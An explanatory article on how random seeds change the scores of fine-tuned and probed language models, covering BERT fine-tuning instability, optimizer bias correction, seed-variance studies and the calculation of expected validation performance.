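# Reporting the expected performance of neural models over random seeds, and why single-run probing results mislead

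## What does a reported score measure, and why does it change between runs?

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and training a neural network involves many such choices. Two training runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models, which often score differently on the same test. The score from one run is therefore a single draw from a range of possible scores. Researchers have proposed several ways to report that range, including expected validation performance, the average score of the best of *n* training runs. The same problem affects probing, a method for finding what information a language model's internal states hold, because a probe is itself a small trained classifier with its own seed.

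### Training, validation and test data

A neural network turns an input into an output using numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples, the training data. The researcher sets the hyperparameters, which training does not adjust, such as the size of the steps (the learning rate), the number of passes over the data (epochs) and the number of layers. A run is one complete training with one seed and one setting of the hyperparameters.

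A network can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, so researchers hold back two other sets of examples. They compare runs on the validation data, which many papers call development data, and keep the best run. Then they score that run on the test data, which they didn't use for training or for choosing the run. The score is usually accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. For tasks that involve finding items in a text, such as names, the score is often F1, which combines the share of the items the model picked out that are correct with the share of all correct items that it found.

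### Pretraining, fine-tuning and probing

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a two-stage routine that became standard for language models of that period. In pretraining, the model processes unlabeled text (for BERT, 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia) and learns mainly to predict hidden words. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters, adds one new output layer for a particular task, and trains all the parameters further on labeled examples. Fine-tuning BERT took at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPU processors, so researchers could repeat it hundreds of times.

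*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. A researcher runs a text *x* through a pretrained model, records the internal representation at some layer *l* (a list of numbers for each word), and trains a separate classifier, the probe, to predict a property *z* from those numbers. The pretrained model is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change. If the probe does well on unseen text, the property can be read from that layer, though Belinkov stresses that the model may not use it.

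Early work of this kind, in 2015, trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the "linear classifier probe" to study individual layers.

Voita and Titov (2020) describe a typical experiment in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They took ELMo, a model pretrained on 5.5 billion words, and trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun, verb or adjective. They used English sentences from the Penn Treebank, with 39,832 for training, 1,700 for validation and 2,416 for testing. Test accuracy was 93.7% from layer 0, 97.5% from layer 1 and 97.3% from layer 2. Layer 1's lead of 3.8 points over layer 0 looks solid, but its lead of 0.2 points over layer 2 could easily be luck in how one probe trained,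 so these scores alone don't show that layer 1 is the best place to read parts of speech.

### What a seed controls

Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds* that the seed starts a pseudorandom number generator. Training uses that generator in several places.

- Weight initialization: parameters that training builds from scratch need starting values. When Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned the larger BERT, that meant the 2,048 parameters of the new output layer, out of 340 million. The program drew them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. In a probe, every parameter starts this way.
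- Data order: the program shuffles the examples and presents them in small batches. Each batch moves the parameters a little, so a different order leads them along a different path.
- Dropout: at each training step the program switches off a random share of the network's units, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them.
- The data split, in some code: if the program also uses the generator to divide the examples into training, validation and test sets, a new seed changes the data as well as the training.

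"We used five seeds" is an incomplete description unless the paper specifies which sources of randomness the seed controlled. Most fine-tuning work before Dodge and colleagues used one seed for both weight initialization and data order, which made it impossible to tell their effects apart.

Small differences at the start of training can affect the result because a neural network's error, as a function of its parameters, has many local minima. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, point out that the random numbers influence which minimum a run settles in, and that some minima work much better than others on new data.

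Fixing the seed does not solve this. Bethard notes that the TensorFlow library has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. Even when a fixed seed reproduces a score exactly, that score is still one sample of the model's performance, and Reimers and Gurevych see no justification for choosing that seed over any other.

### Four layers of chance

Repeating a fine-tuning run or a probe with new seeds shows only part of the random variation in a score, because chance also affects the score before and after that step.

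The first source of variation is the pretraining seed. Most researchers download a finished language model, which comes from a single pretraining run. Repeating that run takes a lot of compute, so there is less evidence about how much this seed matters. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the initial parameters and the composition of the batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. Someone who had downloaded one of those two could not have known from its score alone that it was an outlier.

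Most multi-seed studies vary the next layer, the fine-tuning or probe seed. This seed still affects scores in larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full set of parameters. The mean score varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than under any change of data or recipe in the study. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds on each side of the comparison, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The 7.7-point range comes from three runs of one configuration, so it may not carry over to other models.

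A third source of variation is the choice of training and validation examples. Any dataset is a sample, and a different sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model and might have changed which run scored best. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared this source with others on five tasks, two of which used BERT. For each source, they retrained each model 200 times while holding the other sources fixed. To vary the data, they drew a new training set from the original with replacement and tested on the examples left over. This changed scores more than any other source did. Weight initialization generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as data order.

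Their procedure changes the test examples along with the training examples, however, and the finite test set is a source of chance in its own right. If a model has probability *p* of answering a random question correctly, and its errors are independent, then its measured accuracy on *n* questions has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Bouthillier and colleagues found that this simple model came close to the variation they saw when they resampled the data. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the training data may therefore come from the limited precision of the test.

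The formula gives very different results for different datasets. RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, has 277 validation examples, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 70% would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. For a part-of-speech probe with 97.5% accuracy on the 56,684 test words of the Penn Treebank, the standard deviation is about 0.07 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because errors within a sentence tend to be correlated, which widens the distribution.

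Models that write out their answers can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from using a finite set of questions. Asking each question repeatedly measures the prediction noise, and averaging over the answers reduces it, but neither reduces the data noise. Similarly, running a hundred probe seeds on one frozen model and one test set can estimate the average for that model and test set very precisely, but it doesn't show what another pretraining run or another set of sentences would have given.

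### One run, the mean, or the best of many

Suppose five runs of one method, identical except for the seed, reach accuracies of 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.78. Their mean is 0.67, but a researcher who trained only once could have reported any of the five scores, including the best, 0.78.

All of these can appear in a paper as "the model's accuracy", and "the model scores 85" is just as ambiguous. If a rival method gets 0.70 in its only run, it beats the mean and three of the five single runs but falls eight points below the best run. Either team could therefore claim the better method while reporting accurate numbers.

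The mean estimates the score to expect from training once, which is about 0.67 here. Someone who trains five times and keeps the best run might get 0.78, using five times as much computation. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of runs, so a team with fifty runs of the same method would probably find a score above 0.78 without improving the method. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs or the computing time used to get it.

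In the original BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran "several random restarts" and kept the model that did best on the validation data. Each restart used the same pretrained parameters, with a new shuffle of the data and a new output layer. They disclosed this procedure but not the exact number of restarts. In a 2018 follow-up study, Phang and colleagues reported taking the best of 20 or 100 random initializations to reach comparable test scores.

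Choosing the best run is legitimate when the aim is to obtain one good model, and Bethard counts it among the safe uses of random seeds. But readers are misled if they mistake that run's score for the method's typical performance.

### From score distributions to the two Dodge papers

Researchers were concerned about seeds before BERT. In 2010, Erhan and colleagues showed that networks for recognizing handwritten digits varied widely with the seed. Reimers and Gurevych made the same case for language processing in 2017, using two published systems for finding names in text. Ma and Hovy had reported an F1 of 91.21% for their system, against 90.94% for Lample and colleagues' system, and concluded that theirs was significantly better. Reimers and Gurevych reran both systems, changing only the seed.

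| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21% | 86 | 89.99% | 90.64% | 91.00% |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94% | 41 | 90.19% | 90.81% | 91.14% |

The systems' ranking reversed in the reruns, and none of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system reached its published score. Reimers and Gurevych concluded that researchers should compare distributions of scores over many runs.

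Bethard objects that varying only the seed samples a narrow range of what an architecture can do, since its users would also change the learning rate and other hyperparameters. He examined 85 papers from 2015 to 2021 and judged that 48 used seeds in a risky way. Of these, 24 fixed a single seed and 24 compared methods by varying seeds alone. His objection is much stronger for claims about an architecture in general than for claims about one fixed recipe, such as BERT with stated hyperparameters, where only the seed is left to vary.

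The call for distributions had little effect at first. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined a random sample of fifty papers from EMNLP 2018, a large conference on language processing, and found that only 10% reported a distribution of scores. The paper introduced expected validation performance, the average validation score of the best of *n* runs, plotted as a curve over *n*. The curve shows what a method achieves at each budget, and researchers can compute it from runs that a hyperparameter search has already produced, without further training. ACL Rolling Review, the peer-review system for conferences in the field, drew on the paper for its checklist. Authors now have to make clear whether a result comes from a single run, the maximum over seeds or an average.

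*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), also led by Jesse Dodge, varied only the random seeds in 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four tasks. It kept the hyperparameters fixed, whereas the 2019 paper had searched over them. Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for weight initialization and data order to measure the effect of each. They also proposed starting many runs and stopping the weaker ones early, and they used the curve from the 2019 paper to show how much the best score rose as the number of seeds grew.

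## How much can the random seed alone change a fine-tuned model's score?

When BERT is fine-tuned on a small dataset, changing only the seed can lower its score from good to no better than always guessing the most frequent label. Later studies traced most of these failures to faults in the training recipe. Smaller differences between seeds remain with better recipes and in much larger models, and they sometimes exceed the effect a researcher wants to measure.

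### One recipe, 2,100 runs

Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned the larger BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tests.

- MRPC: do two sentences mean nearly the same thing? (3,700 training examples)
- RTE: does one sentence follow from another? (2,500)
- CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? (8,600)
- SST: is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? (67,000)

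They measured accuracy on RTE and SST, and the average of accuracy and F1 on MRPC. For CoLA they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for random guessing.

Dodge and colleagues varied only the seeds for weight initialization and data order. Every run used three epochs, batches of 16 examples, a learning rate of 0.00002 and dropout of 0.1. They trained one model for every pairing of 25 initialization seeds with 25 data-order seeds, for 625 runs per task. On SST, the largest dataset, they used 15 of each, for 225 runs. The table gives the results on the validation data in points, where 100 is a perfect score.

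| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most frequent label | 75 | 53 | 0 | 51 |
| BERT scores in two earlier papers | 90.7, 88.0 | 70.0, 70.4 | 62.1, 60.6 | 92.5, 93.2 |
| Best run | 91.4 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 95.1 |
| Standard deviation, all runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
| Average standard deviation with the initialization seed fixed | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Average standard deviation with the data-order seed fixed | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

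On RTE, the best run beat the better published score by almost seven points, with no change to the method. On MRPC, it also beat the published scores of XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three newer models with improved pretraining. These comparisons are unfair because the best run was chosen from 625, while the published scores came from far smaller searches. Dodge and colleagues used them to warn that comparing published scores alone can mislead. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) gave the same warning about models that combine images and text. It found that several of these models performed similarly under the same training conditions, though they had looked different in their original papers.

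The standard deviations on the three small tasks are large, but they describe the scores poorly because the scores don't form a single cluster. Some runs diverged and scored about as well as always guessing the most frequent label. On MRPC and RTE, the scores of runs with the worst seeds form two separate clusters, one of them around that baseline score.

A few diverged runs can account for most of a standard deviation. If every normal run on CoLA scored 62 and every diverged run scored 0, divergence in fewer than 3% of runs would be enough to produce the observed standard deviation of 10.1 points. On SST, where Dodge and colleagues reported no divergence, the standard deviation was 0.28 points, which corresponds to only two or three of the 873 validation sentences.

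### Fixing one of the two seeds barely helps

Dodge and colleagues found that weight initialization and data order contribute comparably to the variance, but this doesn't mean each explains half of it. On MRPC, fixing the initialization seed lowers the standard deviation only from 6.1 to 5.8 points, and fixing the data order lowers it to 5.9.

The published figures imply that on MRPC, initialization alone accounts for roughly 10% of the variance and data order alone for 6%, which leaves 84% that neither seed explains alone. If the two seeds had separate effects that explained everything, the variances that remain when each is fixed would add up to the total. Their sum is about 68 (5.8² + 5.9²), nearly twice the total of about 37 (6.1²). The share that neither seed explains alone is about 86% on RTE and 68% on CoLA. All these shares are approximate because they are calculated from rounded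 standard deviations.

The remainder may come from the pairing of seeds, since an initialization may do well with one data order and badly with another. It may also come from noise that neither seed controls. Dodge and colleagues don't specify which seed, if either, controlled dropout, and graphics processors can add small random differences. Separating these explanations would require several runs of the same pairing, but the experiment had only one run per pairing.

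*AQLoRA* (2026), which tests a resource-efficient fine-tuning method, measures how much scores vary between runs on the small language model phi-1.5. The standard deviation was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. The training code did not make the processor's computations repeatable, so nearly all of the spread may have come from the hardware, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

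The pattern also appears when researchers train a model from scratch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initialization seed, the data-order seed or both, and trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss (the model's error on the text) was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. The paper connects this to earlier findings that a small amount of instability produces most of the variance, so a second source of randomness adds little once the first has made the runs diverge.

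For the same reason, giving two methods the same seeds may not cancel out luck. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds, using the same initialization and batch order for both methods at each seed. If some seeds were lucky for both methods, the two sets of scores would have risen and fallen together. Their correlation was −0.36, so comparing the methods seed by seed made the estimate of their difference less precise. With 15 seeds, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, but it gives no sign of shared luck.

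### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others. For each task, they compared the initialization seeds with the highest and lowest average scores to see whether the difference could be due to chance. They did the same for the data-order seeds. All eight p-values were below 0.05, the usual threshold, so they concluded that the best and worst seeds differ significantly.

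The seeds being compared were chosen after their scores were known. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, one would score highest and another lowest, and those two would look different. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds and 105 among 15. A Bonferroni correction accounts for this choice by multiplying each p-value by the number of possible pairs, up to a maximum of 1. The corrected rows below are calculated from the published table.

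| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialization, published | 0.000002 | 0.00028 | 0.0070 | 0.033 |
| Initialization, corrected | 0.0006 | 0.084 | 1 | 1 |
| Data order, published | 0.0083 | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.000013 |
| Data order, corrected | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.0014 |

Only two of the eight differences, initialization on MRPC and data order on SST, remain significant after the correction. The correction is strict because the pairs overlap, and a single test of all the seeds together would have been a better choice. The data support the claim that some seeds are better in these two cases and leave the other six open.

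Dodge and colleagues also claim that some initializations are good across tasks. Initialization seed 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST, so its ranks add up to seven. If the rankings were pure luck, the probability that any of the 15 seeds used on all four tasks would have a total that low is about 0.2%, based on a count of the possible rankings. They picked this example after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

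Even if the effect is real, it concerns one set of 2,048 starting values in the output layer of one model. Seed 12 would produce different values in another program or architecture. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks with five seeds, including 42, which some programmers consider lucky. They found no seed that did consistently better across tasks.

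### Equal scores can hide different behavior

Seeds can matter even without small datasets or diverged runs, which caused most of the spread in scores so far. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the output layer's initial weights and the data order. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind, so a researcher looking only at that score would call the method very stable.

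They then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. Guessing would give 50%.

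Accuracy varied about as much on three related kinds of sentence. On those with added phrases such as "behind the manager", for example, it ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences, every run scored between 0% and 4%, so this failure seems to come from the method rather than the random seed.

A researcher with a single run could therefore have reported either that BERT ignores the difference between subject and object or that it often respects that difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the runs settled in different local minima that fit the training data equally well. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the contrast between the two tests. Ordinary test examples come from the same source as the training data, so they seldom show which minimum a run reached.

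Two runs can also make different predictions on ordinary examples and still have the same accuracy. If one model is right on exactly the half of the examples that the other gets wrong, both score 50% and the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Du and Nguyen (2023) use this case in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* to argue that the standard deviation is too narrow a measure, and they describe three alternatives that compare predictions one example at a time.

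Pairwise disagreement is the average share of examples on which two runs give different answers. For *m* runs and *n* examples, it is

D = 2 / (*n m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ 1[run *i* and run *j* differ on example *k*],

where the sum covers every pair of runs and every example, and the bracket counts 1 for a difference and 0 otherwise.

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters when all the runs predict the same label most of the time. It equals (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₐ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Du and Nguyen subtract it from 1, so higher values mean less stability.

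Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the runs assign to each label. If there are only two labels, and one run gives the first label 51% while another gives it 49%, the runs predict different labels but the divergence between them is tiny.

Du and Nguyen also compared the models' internal representations, because runs can give identical answers but compute them differently. They found that their measures of stability diverged more when the models were more stable, and they recommend using several.

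In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, two runs disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, 6,526 were answered correctly by all 100 runs and 526 were answered incorrectly by all 100, while the rest depended on the run. These disagreements largely cancel out in overall accuracy. If each answer changed independently of the others, a 6.9% disagreement would give a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points in accuracy. The observed range of 1.2 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, so independent changes could explain much of the variation. A narrow range of scores on a large test set is therefore weak evidence that the models behave alike.

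Zhou and colleagues found the same with RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points (labelled a variance in their table, but their formula gives a standard deviation), yet two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. That disagreement matters to someone who relies on the system's answer to one medical question or studies which questions it gets wrong, but not to someone who only wants to know how often it answers correctly.

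### Why do some runs diverge?

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) tested the two usual explanations for diverged runs, which were that the datasets were too small and that fine-tuning made the model forget what it had learned in pretraining.

To test the effect of dataset size, Mosbach and colleagues cut CoLA, MRPC and another GLUE task, QNLI, to 1,000 training examples each and fine-tuned BERT with 25 seeds. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data. But three epochs on a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. When they trained on the small datasets for as many steps as on the full ones, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA, so the shortage of steps had caused the instability. The models were still less accurate, as one would expect with less data.

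Mosbach and colleagues examined forgetting by restoring the pretrained weights of fine-tuned models, starting from the top layer. Restoring about 10 of the 24 layers often recovered the models' ability to predict hidden words, so the damage was mainly in the upper layers. The failed runs had also never learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of one half. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that training had failed first and that this caused the forgetting.

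The failure shows up in the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the error. Training uses them to set how far each parameter moves. In a failed run on RTE, the gradients were large only near the top of the network and had almost vanished in the lower layers, which therefore barely changed. In a successful run, they were also small at first but began to grow after about 70 steps. This comparison of two runs shows what the failure looked like but doesn't establish what caused it.

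Better evidence on the cause comes from changing the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. BERT's developers used a modified version of a standard optimizer called Adam. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and another of their squares, *v*, and moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. Both averages start at zero, so they are too low at the beginning. Standard Adam corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate at step *t* by

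√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where β₁ is usually 0.9 and β₂ is 0.999. The BERT version left out this bias correction, and popular software libraries copied it.

The formula gives a factor of about 0.15 at step 10, so the uncorrected version takes steps about 6.5 times as large as standard Adam's. A three-epoch run on RTE lasts only about 470 steps, and the factor is still 0.61 at the end. On a large dataset, the factor approaches 1 early in training and the omission hardly matters, which explains why small datasets seemed to be the problem. The recipe also raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training. This offsets part of the error, but runs were more stable with both the gradual increase and the correction.

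Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, independently reached the same diagnosis. They fine-tuned the larger BERT with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the runs on RTE ended below 55% accuracy, close to guessing. The correction sharply reduced the variation between seeds on all four datasets. They list Dodge and colleagues' study among those that used the uncorrected optimizer, so many of the bad seeds in its 2,100 runs were probably bad only in combination with that optimizer.

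### How far do better recipes help?

As a simple remedy, Mosbach and colleagues proposed keeping the learning rate at 0.00002, restoring the bias correction and training for 20 epochs instead of three. They compared this recipe with BERT's original one over 25 seeds. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task | Original recipe, mean | New recipe, mean | Best run, original | Best run, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
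| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) | 64.6 | 65.3 |

The new recipe raised the means by 6 to 17 points but the best scores by less than four. It mainly gets rid of bad runs, so a researcher no longer needs dozens of attempts to find a good one. A low standard deviation can also mislead. On RTE, the original recipe's was only 4.5 points because the typical run did no better than guessing.

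On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of 10.1 points, while Mosbach and colleagues found 25.6 with the same model, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Differences in software, or in when each team took the score during training, might explain the gap. Whatever the reason, knowing the main hyperparameters was not enough to predict how often runs would fail.

Twenty epochs take almost seven times as much computing as three. Mosbach and colleagues consider this acceptable because the datasets are small and fewer repeats are needed. To use less computing, Zhang and colleagues replaced the top one to six layers of the pretrained model with random values, because they thought these layers were too specialized in predicting hidden words. With the corrected optimizer and three epochs, this raised mean accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 72.6% and lowered the standard deviation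 from 2.5 to 1.6 points. Adding longer training gave a mean of 73.1% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On CoLA, however, the same combination gave a lower mean and a higher standard deviation than the corrected optimizer alone.

Zhang and colleagues also retested several published methods for stabilizing fine-tuning and found that most helped much less once the optimizer was correct. Some may have been compensating for the missing correction. A researcher with only the published comparisons could have taken these methods for general improvements.

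None of this removes the effect of the seed entirely. Mosbach and colleagues trained successful RTE runs until their training loss was close to zero and still found clear differences in validation accuracy. Because these models had already fitted the training examples, we can't expect further training to remove those differences.

Whether the corrected optimizer prevents diverged runs also depends on the other settings. Du and Nguyen used it but deliberately raised the learning rate, to 0.00005 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa, and 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-large averaged 69.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.2 points over five seeds, on the version of RTE in SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE. A spread that wide would be hard to produce unless some runs had failed.

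### Larger models: when the seed matters more than the method

Scores can still vary widely between seeds in models with billions of parameters. The 7.7-point range in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, from three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, came from one poor run. Two runs scored about 76 and the third 68.7. In the poor run, the model failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and it scored about 20 points lower on logic questions. This looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. Three runs are too few to show how often it happens, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

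Other properties of the same three models hardly changed. All three reasoned in Greek, as intended, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. The seed can therefore make one measurement useless for comparing methods while leaving another usable.

Seed noise can also look like a meaningful trend. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model once, with seed 42, on each of four amounts of training data. Errors fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, apparently because of the extra data, and the confidence interval for one of the step-to-step changes excluded zero.

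The trend disappeared with three new seeds. The mean error at the four sizes ranged from 3.97% to 4.07%, a difference of one test item in 1,000, and the size with the lowest error varied by seed. The confidence interval had been misleading because it accounted for randomness in the choice of test items but not in training. The seed changed the results on 6.2% of the items, a larger share than any difference between training sizes.

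Using only a few seeds can also give a misleading picture of a method's stability. In *AQLoRA*'s experiments on phi-1.5, the new method seemed much less reproducible than the standard one when each was run with three seeds. The ratio between their variances was 71 (p = 0.03), but it fell to 1.9 with four seeds per method and 1.2 with six. Comparing the stability of two methods takes many more runs than comparing their average scores.

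In some conditions, the seed determines whether training works at all. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 on data in which 40% of the labels were wrong. With one seed the model was unharmed, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed, so an average over the three runs would not describe any of them. The paper concludes that this amount of noise is near a threshold where small differences determine the outcome.

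### Larger models: when the effect exceeds the noise

A few runs are enough when the effect is large. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studied how fine-tuning can make models stop writing valid reasoning before they answer. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions, the share of answers with valid reasoning fell to about 10% after 400 training steps and to zero by step 700 with both seeds tested. Across 24 combinations of model, training method and dataset, the final shares from the two seeds differed by at most 6.6 points. Two seeds are enough to establish a collapse to zero, but not to rank the two remedies the paper compares, whose order changed with the model and task.

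Smaller gaps between two methods' mean scores have to be judged against the uncertainty of those means. If each method has *n* runs and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the gap is about *s*√(2/*n*). *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the help of a search engine, using five seeds per method. The new method got 42.8% of answers exactly right and an older one 40.4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The gap of 2.4 points is nearly five times its standard error of about 0.5 points, so luck with seeds is unlikely to explain it. The results show no difference between the new method and another rival, which scored 42.9%.

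Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, report a wider gap with only three seeds. They trained a half-billion-parameter model to find and repair errors in computer programs. After one round of corrections, their method repaired 18.9% of the programs and the standard method 13.9%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.03 points respectively. Their method's worst run beat the standard method's best. After four rounds, the standard method's standard deviation was 0.8 points, so the earlier 0.03 was probably a coincidence among three runs. Their results for models with 8 and 16 billion parameters come from single runs, so they don't show how much scores vary between seeds at the sizes where repeated runs would take the most compute.

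Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can also give results that vary little between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used it on programming problems and compared three rules for filtering the tests that the model's programs had to pass. With three seeds per rule, the success rates of the 32-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points for two of the rules, and those of the 7-billion-parameter model about 0.7 to 1.0. The strictest filter consistently led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. The larger model varied less here, but the 35-billion-parameter model with the 7.7-point range shows that a large model can still vary widely between seeds.

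An effect can keep the same direction across seeds even when its size varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most variable case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful than the originals in every case. A single run would have been enough to show that, but not to show that one dataset is slightly safer than another.

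With enough seeds, a researcher can also check whether a gap between two methods reflects typical runs or a few bad ones. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did this for LoRA and full fine-tuning on a test of whether models recognize unsafe prompts, and found that the typical LoRA run was worse. Between 76% and 95% of the gap remained after the study dropped the best and worst fifth of the runs, and on one model 10 of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. The check was needed because the two methods' standard deviations differed fivefold, so a few failed LoRA runs could have produced the gap in averages.

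That result held only for learning rates fixed in advance. When the study selected the learning rates instead, every LoRA run came within one point of the median for full fine-tuning. Running fifteen seeds was enough to rule out chance as the cause of the original gap, but not to show that the gap would persist under another training recipe.

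## How is expected validation performance calculated?

Expected validation performance is a weighted average of existing validation scores. For a budget of one run, all scores have equal weight. As the budget grows, the highest scores get more weight. Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues named the method in *Show Your Work* (2019). Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst had already published the formula as "best-out-of-*n* performance" in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018), mainly to deal with random seeds.

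### From one run to the best of *n*

Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a single run scores *v* or less. The best of *n* runs scores *v* or less only if all *n* of them do. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, their probabilities multiply:

P(best of *n* ≤ *v*) = *F*(*v*)ⁿ.

For example, if 90% of runs score 0.70 or less, the best of ten runs has only a 35% chance of doing so (0.9¹⁰).

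An average also requires the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. This is the probability that it is *v* or less, minus the probability that it is below *v*. Multiplying each possible score by its probability and adding up the results gives

expected best of *n* = Σ *v* × [P(one run ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(one run < *v*)ⁿ].

A sum is enough here because accuracy on a finite validation set can take only a finite number of values.

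Nobody knows the true *F*, so Card and colleagues replace it with the distribution of the scores they observed. Suppose a researcher has trained *B* models and sorted their scores from the lowest, *v*(1), to the highest, *v*(*B*). The share of runs that scored *v*(*i*) or less is *i*/*B*, and the share below it is (*i* − 1)/*B*. The estimate is therefore

Σ *v*(*i*) × [(*i*/*B*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)ⁿ],

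where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *B*. Ties cause no trouble, because the weights of tied runs simply add up.

Statisticians call this a plug-in estimator because it puts the observed distribution into the formula in place of the true one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) label it V and compare it with two alternatives in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*.

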